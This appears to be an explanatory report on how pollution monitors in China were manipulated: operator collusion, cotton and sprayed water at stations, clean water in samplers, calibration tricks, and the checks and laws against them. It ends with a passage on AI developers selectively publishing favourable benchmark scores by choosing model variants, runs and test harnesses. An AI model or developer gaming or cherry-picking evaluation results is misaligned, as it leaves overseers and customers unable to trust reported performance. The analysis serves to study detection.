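| Reported PM10 | −4.1% | −7% to −1% |
| Reported air quality index | −3.2% | −6% to −1% |
| Satellite-based PM2.5, daily | +0.1% | −3% to +3% |
| Satellite-based PM2.5, monthly, second source | −0.9% | −3% to +1% |

In conference slides, Fisman and colleagues round the fall in reported PM2.5 to 6%. Cities with such contracts reported an average of 54 micrograms of PM2.5, so the fall is about 3 micrograms. That is much smaller than the jump of about 35 micrograms in PM10 when stations first became automatic, though PM2.5 is only part of PM10. How much this reduction helped a leader would have depended on how far the city was from its target.

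 How much 3 micrograms helped a particular leader would have depended on how far the city was from its target.

The fall in reported PM2.5 does not seem to come from buying monitoring services in general. Fisman and colleagues compared cities that signed with their own operator to cities that signed with one of the other five companies in the same month. Reported PM2.5 fell by 7.9% more in the first group, but satellite values showed no difference.

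Every version of the analysis shows a fall in reported PM2.5, but the 5.4% estimate depends partly on which adjustments one accepts. With fewer adjustments, the fall is about 3% and significant only at the 10% level.

### Fewer penalties for nearby plants

A city has less reason to punish the factories near its monitoring stations when those stations show cleaner air. Fisman and colleagues compared penalties for firms within 15 kilometres of a station with penalties for firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, which are too distant to affect the readings much.

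After a contract, the probability that a nearby firm received an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter fell by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points relative to distant firms. The average probability was 2.9%, so the paper's figures imply a relative fall of 76% to 93%, although the slides give it as 44%. Penalties for water, noise and soil pollution did not change.

Much of this gap arose because distant firms' probability of being penalized rose by 1.3 percentage points, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. This implies that the probability for nearby firms fell by about 0.9 points, or roughly a third. Nearby firms had about twice the assets of distant ones and emitted more, so the bureaus appear to have shifted their attention from large polluters to smaller ones. Axbard and Deng had found the opposite when the stations were first installed.

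The drop in penalties also makes it less likely that the lower readings came from a real clean-up. A city trying to reduce industrial pollution around its stations would probably not have punished fewer of the plants there. It could still have lowered the readings by washing the streets or restricting traffic.

### How more than 100% of an improvement can disappear

Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the reform. They calculated this in three steps:

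1. They measured how satellite-based PM2.5 changed in each city between the last quarter of 2015 and the last quarter of 2018.
2. Among the more polluted half of cities, they compared those that had signed with their own operator with those that had not. PM2.5 improved by 0.56 micrograms less in the cities with contracts.
3. They divided this by Axbard and Deng's estimate of what the monitoring programme achieved, a fall of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. Dividing 0.56 by 0.86 gives 65%, and dividing it by 0.42 gives 133%, which they round to 130%.

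A share above 100% means that the loss was larger than the programme's average benefit. Taken literally, it implies that the city's air was dirtier than it would have been without automatic stations. This could happen if falsely low readings protected officials better than no readings, so that they enforced the rules less than before. But the share can also exceed 100% because the two numbers come from different studies and different groups of cities.

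Over the three years, PM2.5 in the more polluted half fell by 1.9 micrograms on average, so it would still have fallen by roughly 1.4 in a city with a contract.

The estimate is very rough. The 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 1.00, and that uncertainty alone widens the range from 65–130% to 13–240%. In the less polluted half of cities, the difference had the opposite sign and was far too imprecise to interpret.

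The two numbers also measure different things. The denominator is the benefit of the new stations that arrived in 2015, not of handing them to private operators a year later. It may also be too small. A fall of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms is only 1% to 2% of the average PM2.5 reading at those stations, while Axbard and Deng estimate that one extra station lowered AOD by 3%. If the range describes the effect of one station, a typical city with three gained more and lost a smaller share of that gain. The calculation is reasonable evidence that cities with contracts improved less, but the percentage deserves little weight.

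### How strong the case for collusion is

Cities decided whether and when to sign, so the contracts were not random. The cities that signed were larger and more polluted, with reported PM2.5 of 54 micrograms per cubic meter, against 43 elsewhere. Comparing each city with its own past accounts for constant differences like these, but not for anything else that changed at the same time as the contract.

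Fisman and colleagues find that readings were neither falling nor rising before the contract. A fall would have suggested that cities rewarded operators that were already lenient, while a rise would have suggested that operators might have kept readings high to extract contracts.

A third possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that pressure over pollution led to both the contract and the manipulation, without any bargain between the city and the company that runs its stations. A party secretary facing such pressure might order staff both to buy more monitoring equipment and to spray water around the stations. If the company won the contract because its technicians were already there, reported pollution would fall just after the contract. The comparison with cities that bought from other companies makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

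The satellite comparison has limits too. When daily satellite-based PM2.5 is 1% higher, reported PM2.5 is on average only about 0.3% higher. The satellite values come from a weather model with cells roughly 55 kilometres across, so they blur local changes near a single station. If they captured only about three-tenths of a real change, a true fall of 5.4% would appear as a fall of about 1.7%, well inside the confidence interval. The 0.3 coefficient doesn't measure that fraction exactly, because it predicts ground readings from satellite values rather than the reverse, but it is a reason not to read too much into the flat satellite line.

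The monthly satellite values are fairly good evidence against this objection. They use cells about 11 kilometres across and follow the reported figures much more closely, with a coefficient of 0.96. Part of that agreement comes from calibrating the satellite values against ground stations, so they are not fully independent. But calibration should have lowered them along with the reported readings, and they still fell by only 0.9%. AOD within 5 kilometres of the stations, measured on an even finer grid, did not fall either. A real improvement of 5% over the area around the stations is therefore unlikely, although these data might not show a clean-up of a few streets.

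It is unknown what the operators did. Fisman and colleagues have no record of an agreement, and they did not observe any operator altering a reading or letting someone else do so. They suspect spraying, and the rainfall data weakly support this. After a contract, reported PM2.5 fell by 5.4% in quarters with average rainfall but by 3.4% when rainfall was one standard deviation higher. Spraying would add less when rain had already cleaned the air, but other local measures against dust would show the same pattern.

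Collusion is the simplest single explanation for the preference for the city's own operator, the lower readings, the flat satellite values and the drop in penalties, although each of these results has another possible cause.

Its effect on national figures must have been small. Cities with such contracts supplied about 13% of the daily station readings, so a 5.4% understatement there would lower the national average by less than 1%. The opening chart in Fisman and colleagues' paper shows that the worst monthly station readings keep falling after 2016 while satellite values stay flat. Contracts in 34 cities can probably explain only a little of this gap. Clean-up close to the stations may explain more, since the satellite values are too coarse to capture it.

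The ministry could have barred operators from selling to the cities whose stations they ran. Fisman and colleagues know of no public explanation of why it did not, but they suggest such a ban might have discouraged companies from bidding. Their data end in 2018. They did not study the second round of contracts, from 2019 to 2021, because the pandemic had changed what the central government expected of city leaders.

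## Documented tampering with automatic monitors and the law against it

Fisman and colleagues inferred collusion from contracts and pollution readings but did not observe anyone altering a monitor. Courts, ministries and police have caught people tampering with monitors, and their records describe some of the methods. In the cases described in most detail, people tampered before the instrument produced a reading, so encrypting and transmitting the reading gave no protection.

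### Cotton and water at city stations

TRT World reports that local environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed air quality sensors with cotton and removed surveillance tapes. Cotton traps some particles before they reach the instrument, so the reading is false even though the station transmits it correctly. The case came before the city's intermediate court in 2016. The legal scholar Yang Zhiqiong, in *The Judicial Dilemma of Data Crime in China and the Way Out*, lists it as the country's first case of interference with an environmental monitoring system.

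The court treated the cotton as damage to a computer information system, and the Supreme People's Court later published the judgment as Guiding Case 104, a model for lower courts. The offence covers people who delete, alter or interfere with a system's functions so that it can't run normally. *Criminal Law Qualitative Analysis of Interference Sampling Behavior in Environmental Monitoring*, a legal article, argues that physically blocking a sampler doesn't fit this definition. It says the courts considered whether the system could still serve its purpose, instead of applying the statute's test of whether it could still run. The objection has some merit, because the station's computer kept working properly with the air that reached it.

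In the autumn of 2017, the environment ministry caught officials in Xinyu and Xinyang spraying water on the sensors of automatic monitoring stations. TRT World reports that the two local governments dismissed the officials responsible or gave them administrative punishments, and it mentions no prosecution.

The ministry said that spraying water on a sampling point "disrupts the normal operations of air quality monitoring", whether or not the officials admitted tampering or the readings changed noticeably. This made such cases easier to punish. Cities also spray streets to settle dust, so an official could plausibly claim to have been cleaning the air, but investigators don't have to disprove that claim or calculate how much pollution the water removed.

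By then, the ministry had put its 1,436 stations under central control and denied local authorities access to the equipment. That made it harder to put cotton in a sampler, but people could still spray water at an inlet without opening the station.

### Clean water in a factory's sampler

The best-described factory case concerns waste water, but the monitoring works much as it does in a chimney. A pump takes a sample to an analyser, which sends its readings to the regulator. The Xuancheng environment bureau's *Typical case* (2024) describes how inspectors in the Anhui city caught a textile company.

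The inspectors visited between 5 and 7 September 2023 to follow up a complaint. They checked the firm's automatic readings of chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure of organic pollution in water, and saw that several had risen above the limit and then suddenly dropped below it. Video from those hours, on 14 June, 18 June and 13 August, showed three workers closing the valve that fed the automatic sampler and pouring tap water and purified water into a filter just above it, so the analyser no longer measured the factory's actual discharge. The bureau presents this as the crime of polluting the environment.

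The sudden drops alone would have been weak evidence, since a treatment plant can also recover quickly from a fault. The inspectors needed the video to distinguish tampering from a recovery, and the first recording was almost 12 weeks old when they watched it. The workers also attracted attention by waiting until the readings had exceeded the limit. If they had added clean water before each discharge, the readings would not have spiked.

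The Ministry of Public Security announced a more serious case in June 2026. The head of the waste-water station at a pharmaceutical factory in Chongqing had interfered with its automatic monitors and secretly discharged untreated water, with the tacit approval of company officials. According to Global Times, COD at the outlet exceeded the standard by nearly 12 times. The newspaper doesn't say how the station head interfered with the monitors or whether anyone was sentenced.

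The same police announcement included a case from Shaoxing, in Zhejiang province, where a suspect surnamed Shan and others made and sold chips that interfered with vehicle exhaust tests. Although the case didn't involve chimney monitors, it shows that people can also falsify a measurement electronically, without altering the gas. Such tools can also become a business, as the police traced production sites, a sales network and the places where customers used the chips.

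### Coal plants named for false data

Public accounts of fraud at coal plants give much less detail. Eco-Business' *False emissions reporting undermines China’s pollution fight*, published around the start of 2016, reports that a 2013 government audit found hundreds of power firms had falsified emissions data. In November 2015, the environment ministry named two generators in Liaoning province for data fraud. The article doesn't specify whether they altered a monitor, its settings or the stored figures.

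The environmental group Greenpeace found that some plants in Jiangsu province had reported negative emissions. Actual emissions cannot be negative, but these values don't prove fraud, because an analyser whose zero point has drifted can read slightly below zero when the gas is very clean. This explanation is less convincing here because Greenpeace also found that all 12 plants it investigated had exceeded their limits for SO2 and nitrogen oxides in 2015.

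A manager at a state-owned power company described how plants that supply both electricity and heat could make their power generation look more efficient than it was without tampering with the monitors. Regulators didn't directly monitor the coal used for heating, so a plant could report some of the coal it burned for electricity as heating coal.

### From fines to criminal charges

Falsifying data historically carried lower penalties than exceeding an emission limit, but fines for related offences could be large. According to Eco-Business, at least ten thermal power companies had paid 519 million yuan in fines since 2013 for misusing emissions control equipment to meet targets and obtain subsidies, an average of at most about 52 million yuan each. A 300-megawatt unit that falsely claimed the ultra-low subsidy would gain about 13.5 million yuan a year, so the average fine equalled roughly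 four years of that gain. A company with several units could recover the fine sooner, and the fine would do little to deter a company that expected to escape detection.

An amended environmental protection law took effect at the start of 2015. It allowed authorities to impose unlimited fines, threaten closure, and punish responsible officials as well as firms. Ma Jun, director of a Chinese organisation that campaigns for better pollution data, told Eco-Business that the law even provided for jail, "but so far we haven't seen many cases like that".

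A later national regulation on discharge permits, adopted in December 2020, dealt more directly with monitors. It allows authorities to fine a polluter that alters or forges monitoring data, and to restrict or suspend its production. The Shanghai environment bureau mentions the regulation in its explanation of its revised rules on falsified monitoring.

The criminal rules come from a judicial interpretation, a document in which China's highest judicial bodies instruct courts and prosecutors how to apply a law. The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution service, issued the current interpretation on pollution crimes in August 2023. They amended it on 27 March 2026, effective 30 March, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026).

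Ji (2026), in a report on the amendment for the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes the new wording. Staff of a major polluter commit the crime of polluting the environment if they do both of the following:

1. They alter or forge automatic monitoring data, or interfere with the automatic monitoring equipment.
2. They discharge a pollutant that the state requires the firm to monitor automatically.

The list of pollutants already included SO2 and nitrogen oxides. The amendment added particulate matter, volatile organic compounds, total phosphorus and total nitrogen. Particulate matter is the important addition for coal plants because it covers dust monitors.

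The quoted provision sets no minimum tonnage and doesn't require the discharge to exceed a limit. Tampering destroys the best evidence of how much the plant emitted, so if prosecutors had to prove the excess, a thorough falsifier would be harder to convict than a careless one. Prosecutors can still decline to charge minor offences, and courts may be lenient with an offender who repairs the environmental damage.

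If the same conduct also amounts to damaging a computer system, the court applies whichever offence carries the heavier penalty. The new wording settles the objection to Guiding Case 104 only for polluting firms, since it treats interference with their monitors as part of a pollution crime. It doesn't cover an official who puts cotton in a city station, because that official isn't discharging anything, so prosecutors would presumably still have to rely on the computer offence.

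### The acts named in the 2026 Code

The National People's Congress's *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026) took effect on 15 August 2026. It replaces ten older laws, including those on air and water pollution. Article 80 prohibits falsifying monitoring data or instructing others to do so, and it lists examples. The table matches these examples with the cases above, but only approximately, because all the cases began before the Code took effect.

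| Where the tampering happened | Case | Act named in Article 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Air around the inlet | Water sprayed in Xinyu and Xinyang | Altering monitoring conditions |
| Sampler | Cotton in Xi'an | Interfering with sampling |
| Sampling line | Clean water in Xuancheng | Substituting samples |
| Instrument | Interference at the Chongqing factory, method unpublished | Interfering with monitoring equipment |
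| Possibly stored data | Two generators in Liaoning, method unpublished | Tampering with or forging records |

Article 80 also names "fraudulent monitoring", which would cover a laboratory that reports a test it never carried out.

The Code makes it harder for managers to blame their staff, because Article 78 makes the person in charge of a firm responsible for the authenticity, accuracy and completeness of its monitoring data. This applies even if tacit approval of the kind reported in Chongqing doesn't count as an instruction to falsify data. The completeness requirement also matters for selective reporting, which Article 80 doesn't list. If a plant switches off its monitor during its dirtiest hours, its data are incomplete even if it hasn't forged any figures.

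Major polluters must also report abnormal transmissions from their monitors and repair the fault. If the authorities discover abnormal transmissions themselves, they must promptly investigate. Firms with a discharge permit must keep original monitoring records for at least five years. In a case like Xuancheng's, old readings could help inspectors find earlier incidents. The Code doesn't make clear whether firms must also keep the video.

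Another article prohibits anyone from making, importing, selling or using monitoring equipment that doesn't meet national standards. Lawmakers added "importing" during the final session in March. The National People's Congress' *2026 Ecological and Environmental Code Gazette* (2026) explains that the Code gathers the penalties for monitoring offences in one section, so that the same offence carries the same penalty whether it concerns air, water or soil. The Code also raises some fines.

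Much of this was already illegal. The Code probably helps mainly by applying one set of rules to every kind of monitoring and naming the common methods of tampering, which leaves less room to argue about whether blocking a pipe counts as falsifying data.

### Agencies that take samples by hand

Automatic networks are only part of China's monitoring system. CGTN (2026) reported in April that the national environmental monitoring network has 33,000 sites, with more than 50,000 planned by 2030. Firms legally required to monitor their own pollution also hire private agencies, which send technicians to take samples and issue a report. Direct transmission can't protect these reports, because the agency writes them and no instrument sends readings straight to the government.

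In April 2026, inspectors in Shenzhen checked three reports by a testing agency. Each gave a value for moisture content, although the agency had neither taken nor analysed a sample for it. In its *Order to Correct Unlawful Conduct* (2026), the Shenzhen environment bureau's Pingshan office classified this as forging monitoring data. Its evidence included the price quotation for the job and video recordings of the agency's testing work. The office relied on ministry rules already in force before the Code.

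The agencies have a reason to be lenient because polluters choose and pay them, and an agency that reports many violations may lose customers. City stations had a similar problem, since the private operator could win other contracts from the city it was monitoring.

False manual tests can also affect automatic readings, because technicians use manual measurements to set the coefficients in a plant's data unit. A manual result that is 20% too low could make later automatic readings too low as well. None of the agency cases described here involved this.

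Shanghai had penalised 24 testing agencies for false data by 2023 and formally warned another 30 about poor practice. *Exposing the Data-Fraud Tricks of Some Private Environmental Monitoring Agencies* (Lu, August 2026) reported that Anhui had also punished a number of agencies.

The State Council, China's cabinet, tightened the rules for this industry with its *Regulations on Ecological and Environmental Monitoring* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover both government monitoring and the monitoring that firms must do themselves. According to CGTN (2026), authorities can fine organisations and the individuals directly responsible, and in serious cases ban them from the industry.

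Agency staff can also face criminal charges for deliberately issuing false documents. According to Ji, a case is serious enough if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The illegal income is at least 300,000 yuan.
- The offender has already received two or more administrative penalties for false documents within two years.
- The offender issued a large number of false documents within a year and made at least 100,000 yuan from them.
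- Other circumstances make the case serious.

The third condition, new in March 2026, should make it easier to prosecute agencies that sell many cheap reports. An agency that earned 500 yuan from each false report would need 600 of them to reach the 300,000-yuan threshold but only 200 to reach the lower one.

On 19 September 2026, the environment ministry announced a national campaign against fraud by monitoring agencies. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) describes three stages: finding problems across the industry, correcting them, and establishing standard procedures. Agencies must first inspect themselves and list their problems. Officials will then make spot checks for problems that agencies have left out or only pretended to fix.

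An agency has little reason to confess to fraud unless it expects the spot checks to uncover it or hopes for a lighter penalty. The campaign therefore depends heavily on how many checks officials make and how they choose which agencies to check. Xinhua's report contains no figures on inspections or punishments. The campaign was less than three weeks old in early October, too early to judge it by its results.

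### Why case numbers don't measure fraud

A well-documented case proves that somebody used a particular method, but others may have used it without getting caught. The Xinyu and Xinyang cases involved one station each, or two of the 1,436 stations under central control, so 0.14% is only a minimum for the share of stations tampered with.

The known cases are also a biased sample. They probably overrepresent crude tampering, because cotton, water and closed valves leave physical traces and cameras can record the people responsible. Changing a coefficient in a plant's software may leave no trace that an ordinary inspector would recognise. The authorities also choose which cases to publicise, often to warn others, and may prefer those that are easy to explain.

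A rise in prosecutions is ambiguous for a similar reason. The number of cases depends on how much fraud there is and how much of it investigators detect. Suppose 100 plants falsify their data and investigators catch 10% of them. If better detection then raises that share to 20% and the threat of punishment reduces the number of cheating plants to 60, prosecutions rise from 10 to 12 even though fraud has fallen by 40%.

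The March 2026 amendment may also lead to more prosecutions even if nobody behaves differently, because it added new pollutants and a new threshold for testing agencies. The September campaign will probably add more cases. Shanghai's 24 penalties are hard to interpret without knowing how many agencies the city inspected and how it selected them. Unannounced inspections of randomly chosen monitors and agencies would be more informative, since officials could then report the share that failed.

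## Checks on the monitors inside factories and power plants

Catching the workers who poured clean water into a sampler in Xuancheng took a complaint, a visit and weeks-old video. Officials can't investigate every plant that way, so regulators have added checks on the monitors themselves. One is the data quality control system (DQCS), which tests whether the readings from a plant's chimney monitors (CEMS) are authentic.

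### The plant keeps the instrument

The central government keeps local officials away from the city stations, but a CEMS is on the premises of the firm whose emissions it measures. The firm pays for its upkeep, and its staff or contractors have legitimate reasons to open the cabinet, clean the filter and change the settings.

The central government can also compare a city station with its neighbours, but the monitor in a chimney is usually the only instrument measuring the gas there at any given hour. Satellites can give only a rough check on its readings.

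*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) lists the safeguards at the 24,620 plants in the ministry's system. A team designated by the ministry must install the equipment, although China Dialogue reports that firms may do this themselves or hire a third party. Cameras film the equipment around the clock, software looks for abnormal data, and officials discuss the anomalies at monthly meetings. Inspectors must also visit each plant at least once a month, or about 295,000 visits a year in total.

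Buntaine and colleagues seem too confident in concluding that plants and local regulators have "very limited scope to interfere" with the system. Cameras help little if inspectors watch the video only weeks later, as in Xuancheng, and a monthly visit shows only how the equipment is set up that day.

The most direct check is to measure the same gas with a different instrument. *Data reviews are the system's backbone* (Zheng, 2016) describes an inspector who did this at a Beijing power plant in July 2016. He measured the emissions in its 100-metre chimney with portable equipment and compared the results with the company's figures. Such a test is hard to manipulate, but it covers only a short period, and the plant's staff know the inspector is there.

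### Testing a monitor from a distance

The abstract of *Monitoring by Monitoring* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the DQCS as third-party auditing within the CEMS but doesn't list the DQCS's components. Chinese technical standards and provincial rules describe several tools for the same purpose, and the DQCS may not include all of them.

One tool is a record of the instrument's settings. Shandong's 2020 standard for maintaining stack monitors includes a form on which technicians record changes to them. The form shows only the changes technicians report, so automatic reporting by the equipment is more useful. Henan's environmental monitoring centre had such a system developed in 2014, according to the Zhengzhou environment bureau's explanatory note on a provincial standard. If someone lowers a coefficient from 1.0 to 0.8 on a day when readings are near the limit, this kind of system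 lets the regulator see the change as well as the lower readings.

Another tool is a calibration test that someone can start remotely. Standards for remotely maintained monitors provide for a calibration platform, a record of the results and the same two kinds of gas as in routine calibration. In outline, the test works like this:

1. The platform sends a command to the control unit at the plant.
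2. Valves shut off the stack gas and let in the pollutant-free "zero gas".
3. When the reading has settled, the valves let in a gas of certified concentration.
4. The control unit sends both readings back, and the platform compares them with the expected values.
5. If the error is too large, a technician has to recalibrate the monitor or find the fault.

Two gases are enough to detect a linear distortion, in which the monitor reports a + b × C when the true concentration is C. The monitor's reading on the zero gas is a. If it reads R on a second gas with a certified concentration S, then b = (R − a)/S. For example, if a = 0 and the monitor reads 240 on a gas certified at 300 milligrams, then b = 0.8. A plant with true emissions of 230 would then report 184 and appear to meet a limit of 200.

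This test has several gaps:

- Even a test through the whole sampling path can't stop a plant from feeding cleaner gas to the probe between tests.
- A test gas for SO2 doesn't check the oxygen sensor, which also affects the reported value.
- The result depends on the bottle. If a bottle labelled 300 really contains 375, a monitor that reads 20% too low will show exactly 300 and pass.
- A plant that knows when the test will take place can restore the correct settings beforehand.

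Unannounced tests and independently supplied gas would help with the last two. To detect a swapped sample, regulators need other evidence from the plant. The Jiangsu environment department's rules on automatic monitoring of pollution sources (2022) cover cameras and sensors that track production, gas or water treatment, and water and electricity use. If a scrubber's pumps draw no power while the boiler is running at full load, a very low SO2 reading is suspicious even if the analyser passes every gas test.

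Officials decide which plants to investigate partly by comparing data across industries and over time. In Shaanxi, the system identifies abnormal readings and sends the firm an alert on the messaging service WeChat, with a request to verify them and report the cause. This helps get accidental faults repaired quickly, but it also warns a firm that is falsifying data that an inspection may follow.

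Officials can also act without visiting a plant. In 2022, officers in Wuxi found that an electricity company had sent anomalous data without reporting the fault or repairing it in time. They inspected the plant by video conference and fined the company remotely. An explanatory note to a draft standard from the city of Nantong traces the move towards off-site supervision to guidance the environment ministry issued in 2021. As regulators rely more on the data, plants have more to gain from falsifying it, so checks on the monitors become more important.

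The reliability of the checks also depends on who carries them out. Private companies already do most environmental testing in China, and Caixin Global's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) reports that falsification persisted after the work was privatised in 2015. If the plant chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same reason as the testing agencies to be lenient. Even an auditor chosen by the government may want other business from the people it checks, as the operators of the city stations did.

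### Reported pollution rose, then fell

Xiao and colleagues report that the DQCS significantly restricted manipulation and made the data more authentic. Reported concentrations rose as authenticity improved, which they take as a sign that emissions had been substantially underreported. Pollutant concentrations later declined, and the surrounding air became measurably cleaner.

Comparing only the first and last reports can understate the fall in emissions, because the plant starts reporting honestly before it cuts them. Suppose a plant emits 200 milligrams of SO2 per cubic metre and reports 150. The DQCS makes it report honestly, so its reading rises to 200. Because the plant can no longer hide its emissions, it runs its scrubber harder and gets them down to 140. Its reported emissions have fallen by only 7%, from 150 to 140, but its actual emissions have fallen by 30%.

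The initial rise is hard to explain as a real increase in pollution, since a plant has no reason to pollute more when someone starts checking its monitor. But it could partly reflect honest errors, because regular tests would also correct analysers that had drifted. If most of them had drifted downwards, correcting them would raise the average reading.

The later fall is more ambiguous, because plants may have learned to deceive the new system. The improvement in ambient air is therefore important evidence. But pollution in China was falling for many other reasons, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well Xiao and colleagues separated the effect of the DQCS from those other causes. The abstract doesn't describe the comparison or give the number of plants it covers.

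The abstract also gives no effect sizes and doesn't define authenticity. If the measure relies on the DQCS's own test results, data from a plant whose operators had learned to pass the tests would count as authentic. Measures based on the readings, such as long runs of identical values, would avoid that problem but miss cases where operators subtract a fixed percentage from every value. The finding that manipulation fell is plausible, and the rise in reported values supports it, but the abstract doesn't show how much underreporting there was or how much remained.

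### Two trials without published results

Researchers at the Becker Friedman Institute are studying a randomised roll-out of a device that detects manipulation of monitors, to estimate how better monitoring affects firms' production and emissions. A plant that can no longer hide its pollution could clean its exhaust gas or produce less, and the two responses have very different costs. The project page also describes accurate plant-level data as a building block for emissions trading, where a firm could buy fewer permits by underreporting its emissions.

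The page doesn't name the device, which may be the DQCS or something similar. It gives no results, and none appear to be public as of early October 2026.

A separate trial tests whether inspectors use warning signs in existing data. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* describes the project, which Douglas Almond and Shuang Zhang are running with 297 firms. They look for readings above the limit and for patterns that may indicate manipulation, such as repeated identical readings. They report their findings to the central government's inspection teams for a randomly chosen group of firms, but not for the others.

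These inspectors otherwise depend heavily on complaints from the public, which are slow to check and sometimes come from a firm's competitors. Local governments must publish reports after an inspection, so Almond and Zhang can see whether a tip led to a visit. They also plan to measure local air pollution, health and economic output. J-PAL lists the results as forthcoming.

### Complaints about violations that anyone could see

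Buntaine and colleagues have published results from a much larger experiment, but they tested public pressure rather than a new check on the monitors. From May to December 2020, volunteers complained about plants whose published CEMS readings were over the limit. A lottery had determined in advance what would happen if a plant committed a violation:

| Share of plants | Response to a violation |
|---|---|
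| 1/7 | No complaint |
| 1/7 | Private message to the local environmental bureau on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter |
| 1/7 | Private complaint on a government website |
| 3/7 | Call to the government hotline, call to the firm, or both |
| 1/7 | Public Weibo post that tagged the local bureau |

Each day, an algorithm picked out plants whose average over the previous 24 hours was above the limit. Graduate students who didn't know which group a plant was in then removed false alarms. They confirmed violations at 2,363 plants, about one in ten. Volunteers filed 2,941 appeals, at most one per plant each week, and received 1,161 formal responses.

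In the control group, the chance of a violation on any given day was 0.94%. Private appeals reduced this chance by 24% and public appeals by 62%. Public appeals also lowered the average SO2 concentration by 12.2% and COD in wastewater by 3.7%. The effects of private appeals on these two measures were small and not statistically significant.

Whether a private appeal went to the regulator or the firm made no detectable difference, and neither did the channel used. Some private messages included a threat to go to a higher level of government, but the threat had no clear effect on how regulators responded.

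Buntaine and colleagues tested whether visibility mattered by hiring a company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts. Regulators replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the extra attention raised this rate by about 6 percentage points. It also increased the chance of a documented inspection by nearly 65%. The complaints gave regulators no new information about emissions, so these results support the idea that local officials worried about public anger.

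### Cleaner plants or cleaner readings

A plant under pressure can lower its reading by running its scrubber or by tampering with its monitor. If plants always understated their emissions by the same proportion, the percentage changes would still be correct. The results would be misleading only if public appeals made plants understate their emissions more than before. A plant that began multiplying each reading by 0.878 would report the full 12.2% fall without cutting its emissions.

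Buntaine and colleagues looked for two suspicious patterns: days with more than four hours of missing data, and full operating days with an average below 10% of the plant's average for the year. The appeals made neither pattern more common. This is fairly good evidence that plants didn't respond by switching off monitors or reporting absurdly low values, but these tests wouldn't detect moderate falsification. A plant with a yearly average of 100 milligrams and a limit of 200 could change a reading of 250 to 150 without failing either test.

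Appeals also made violations of more than twice the limit less common, and plants moved mostly to levels below 40% of the limit rather than to just under it. Buntaine and colleagues had found during their fieldwork that almost all large plants already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Switching a scrubber back on would produce a large drop like this. Feeding the analyser clean gas would too, but regulators often respond to an appeal by testing emissions on site, which makes tampering risky then.

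The average effect requires very large cuts at a few plants. If the tenth of plants with a confirmed violation had started with three times the average SO2 concentration, they would have had to cut their concentrations by about 42% to lower the group's average by 12.2%. Plants that had been running without their scrubbers could make cuts that large.

Buntaine and colleagues also checked whether plants had compensated for lower concentrations by releasing more gas or water. The recorded flows did not change, which suggests that total emissions fell along with concentrations. But the flow meters are part of the same plant system, so their readings are no more independent than the pollution readings.

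The only independent check uses readings from the city stations. In a randomly chosen 60% of prefectures, 95% of plants were in one of the appeal groups, compared with 70% in the rest. Ambient SO2 was 3.5% lower in the prefectures with more appeals, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that manipulation can't explain all of the improvement at the plants.

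That difference is puzzlingly large. If the appeal groups were the same size, about 16% of plants were in the public group in the prefectures with more appeals and about 12% in the others. Cutting SO2 by 12.2% at an additional 4% of plants would lower the plants' combined emissions by only about 0.5%. The additional private appeals might have lowered emissions slightly more, but ambient air also contains SO2 from other sources, which would dilute the effect.

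Buntaine and colleagues suggest that plants that weren't targeted may also have become more careful. But the plants' own SO2 readings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prefecture, so some of the 3.5% is probably chance, and the ambient data support the plant-level results less strongly than they first appear to. Real cuts are still the more likely explanation, mostly because plants could make them easily and a complaint could bring an inspector with a portable instrument.

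Appeals can only follow violations that appear in the data, so a plant that hides all of its violations never receives one, while an honest plant with the same emissions does. If volunteers made such appeals permanently, plants might have a new reason to falsify their readings. Eight months may have been too short to reveal this effect.

### What each design can separate

| Study | What differs between plants | Randomised | Results |
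|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether the DQCS checks the monitor | Not mentioned in the abstract | Published in 2026 |
| Becker Friedman Institute | Whether a device looks for manipulation | Yes | None public |
| Buntaine and colleagues | How citizens respond to a visible violation | Yes | Published in 2024 |

A randomised roll-out keeps existing differences between plants from distorting a study's results. If regulators had sent the DQCS first to the plants they suspected most, the effect might have been larger than at an ordinary plant. It might have been smaller if they had started with the best-run plants.

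Randomising which plants get the device doesn't solve the problem that the device changes the measurement. If plants behaved like the one in the example, whose reported emissions fell from 150 to 140, a trial that used only CEMS data would correctly find that the device lowered reported emissions by 7%, but it would miss most of the real improvement. Researchers therefore need an outcome that the device doesn't affect, such as inspectors' own measurements or satellite readings around isolated plants. Production data would show whether plants had cut their output.

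The experiment by Buntaine and colleagues has the opposite weakness. Its random assignment gives strong evidence that public appeals lowered the readings, but the monitors were equally open to manipulation in every group. A trial that combined public appeals with the detection device could test whether emissions really fell. If the appeals lowered readings by 12% at plants without the device and by about as much at plants with it, falsification would be an unlikely explanation. If the effect nearly disappeared at plants with the device, much of the apparent clean-up was probably false.

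## Selective reporting of AI test results and how it could be detected

An AI developer tests its own models, much as a power plant with its own chimney monitor measures its own emissions. The tests are usually benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and good results help the developer win customers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most scores for leading models come from the developers themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks to months after release. A developer can mislead readers without altering any figure, because one model can produce many genuine scores and the developer chooses which to publish.

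### Where a developer can choose

Before a release, a developer usually has several variants of a model. The developer can run each variant more than once, let it reason for longer, or change the harness, the software that sets the model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another.

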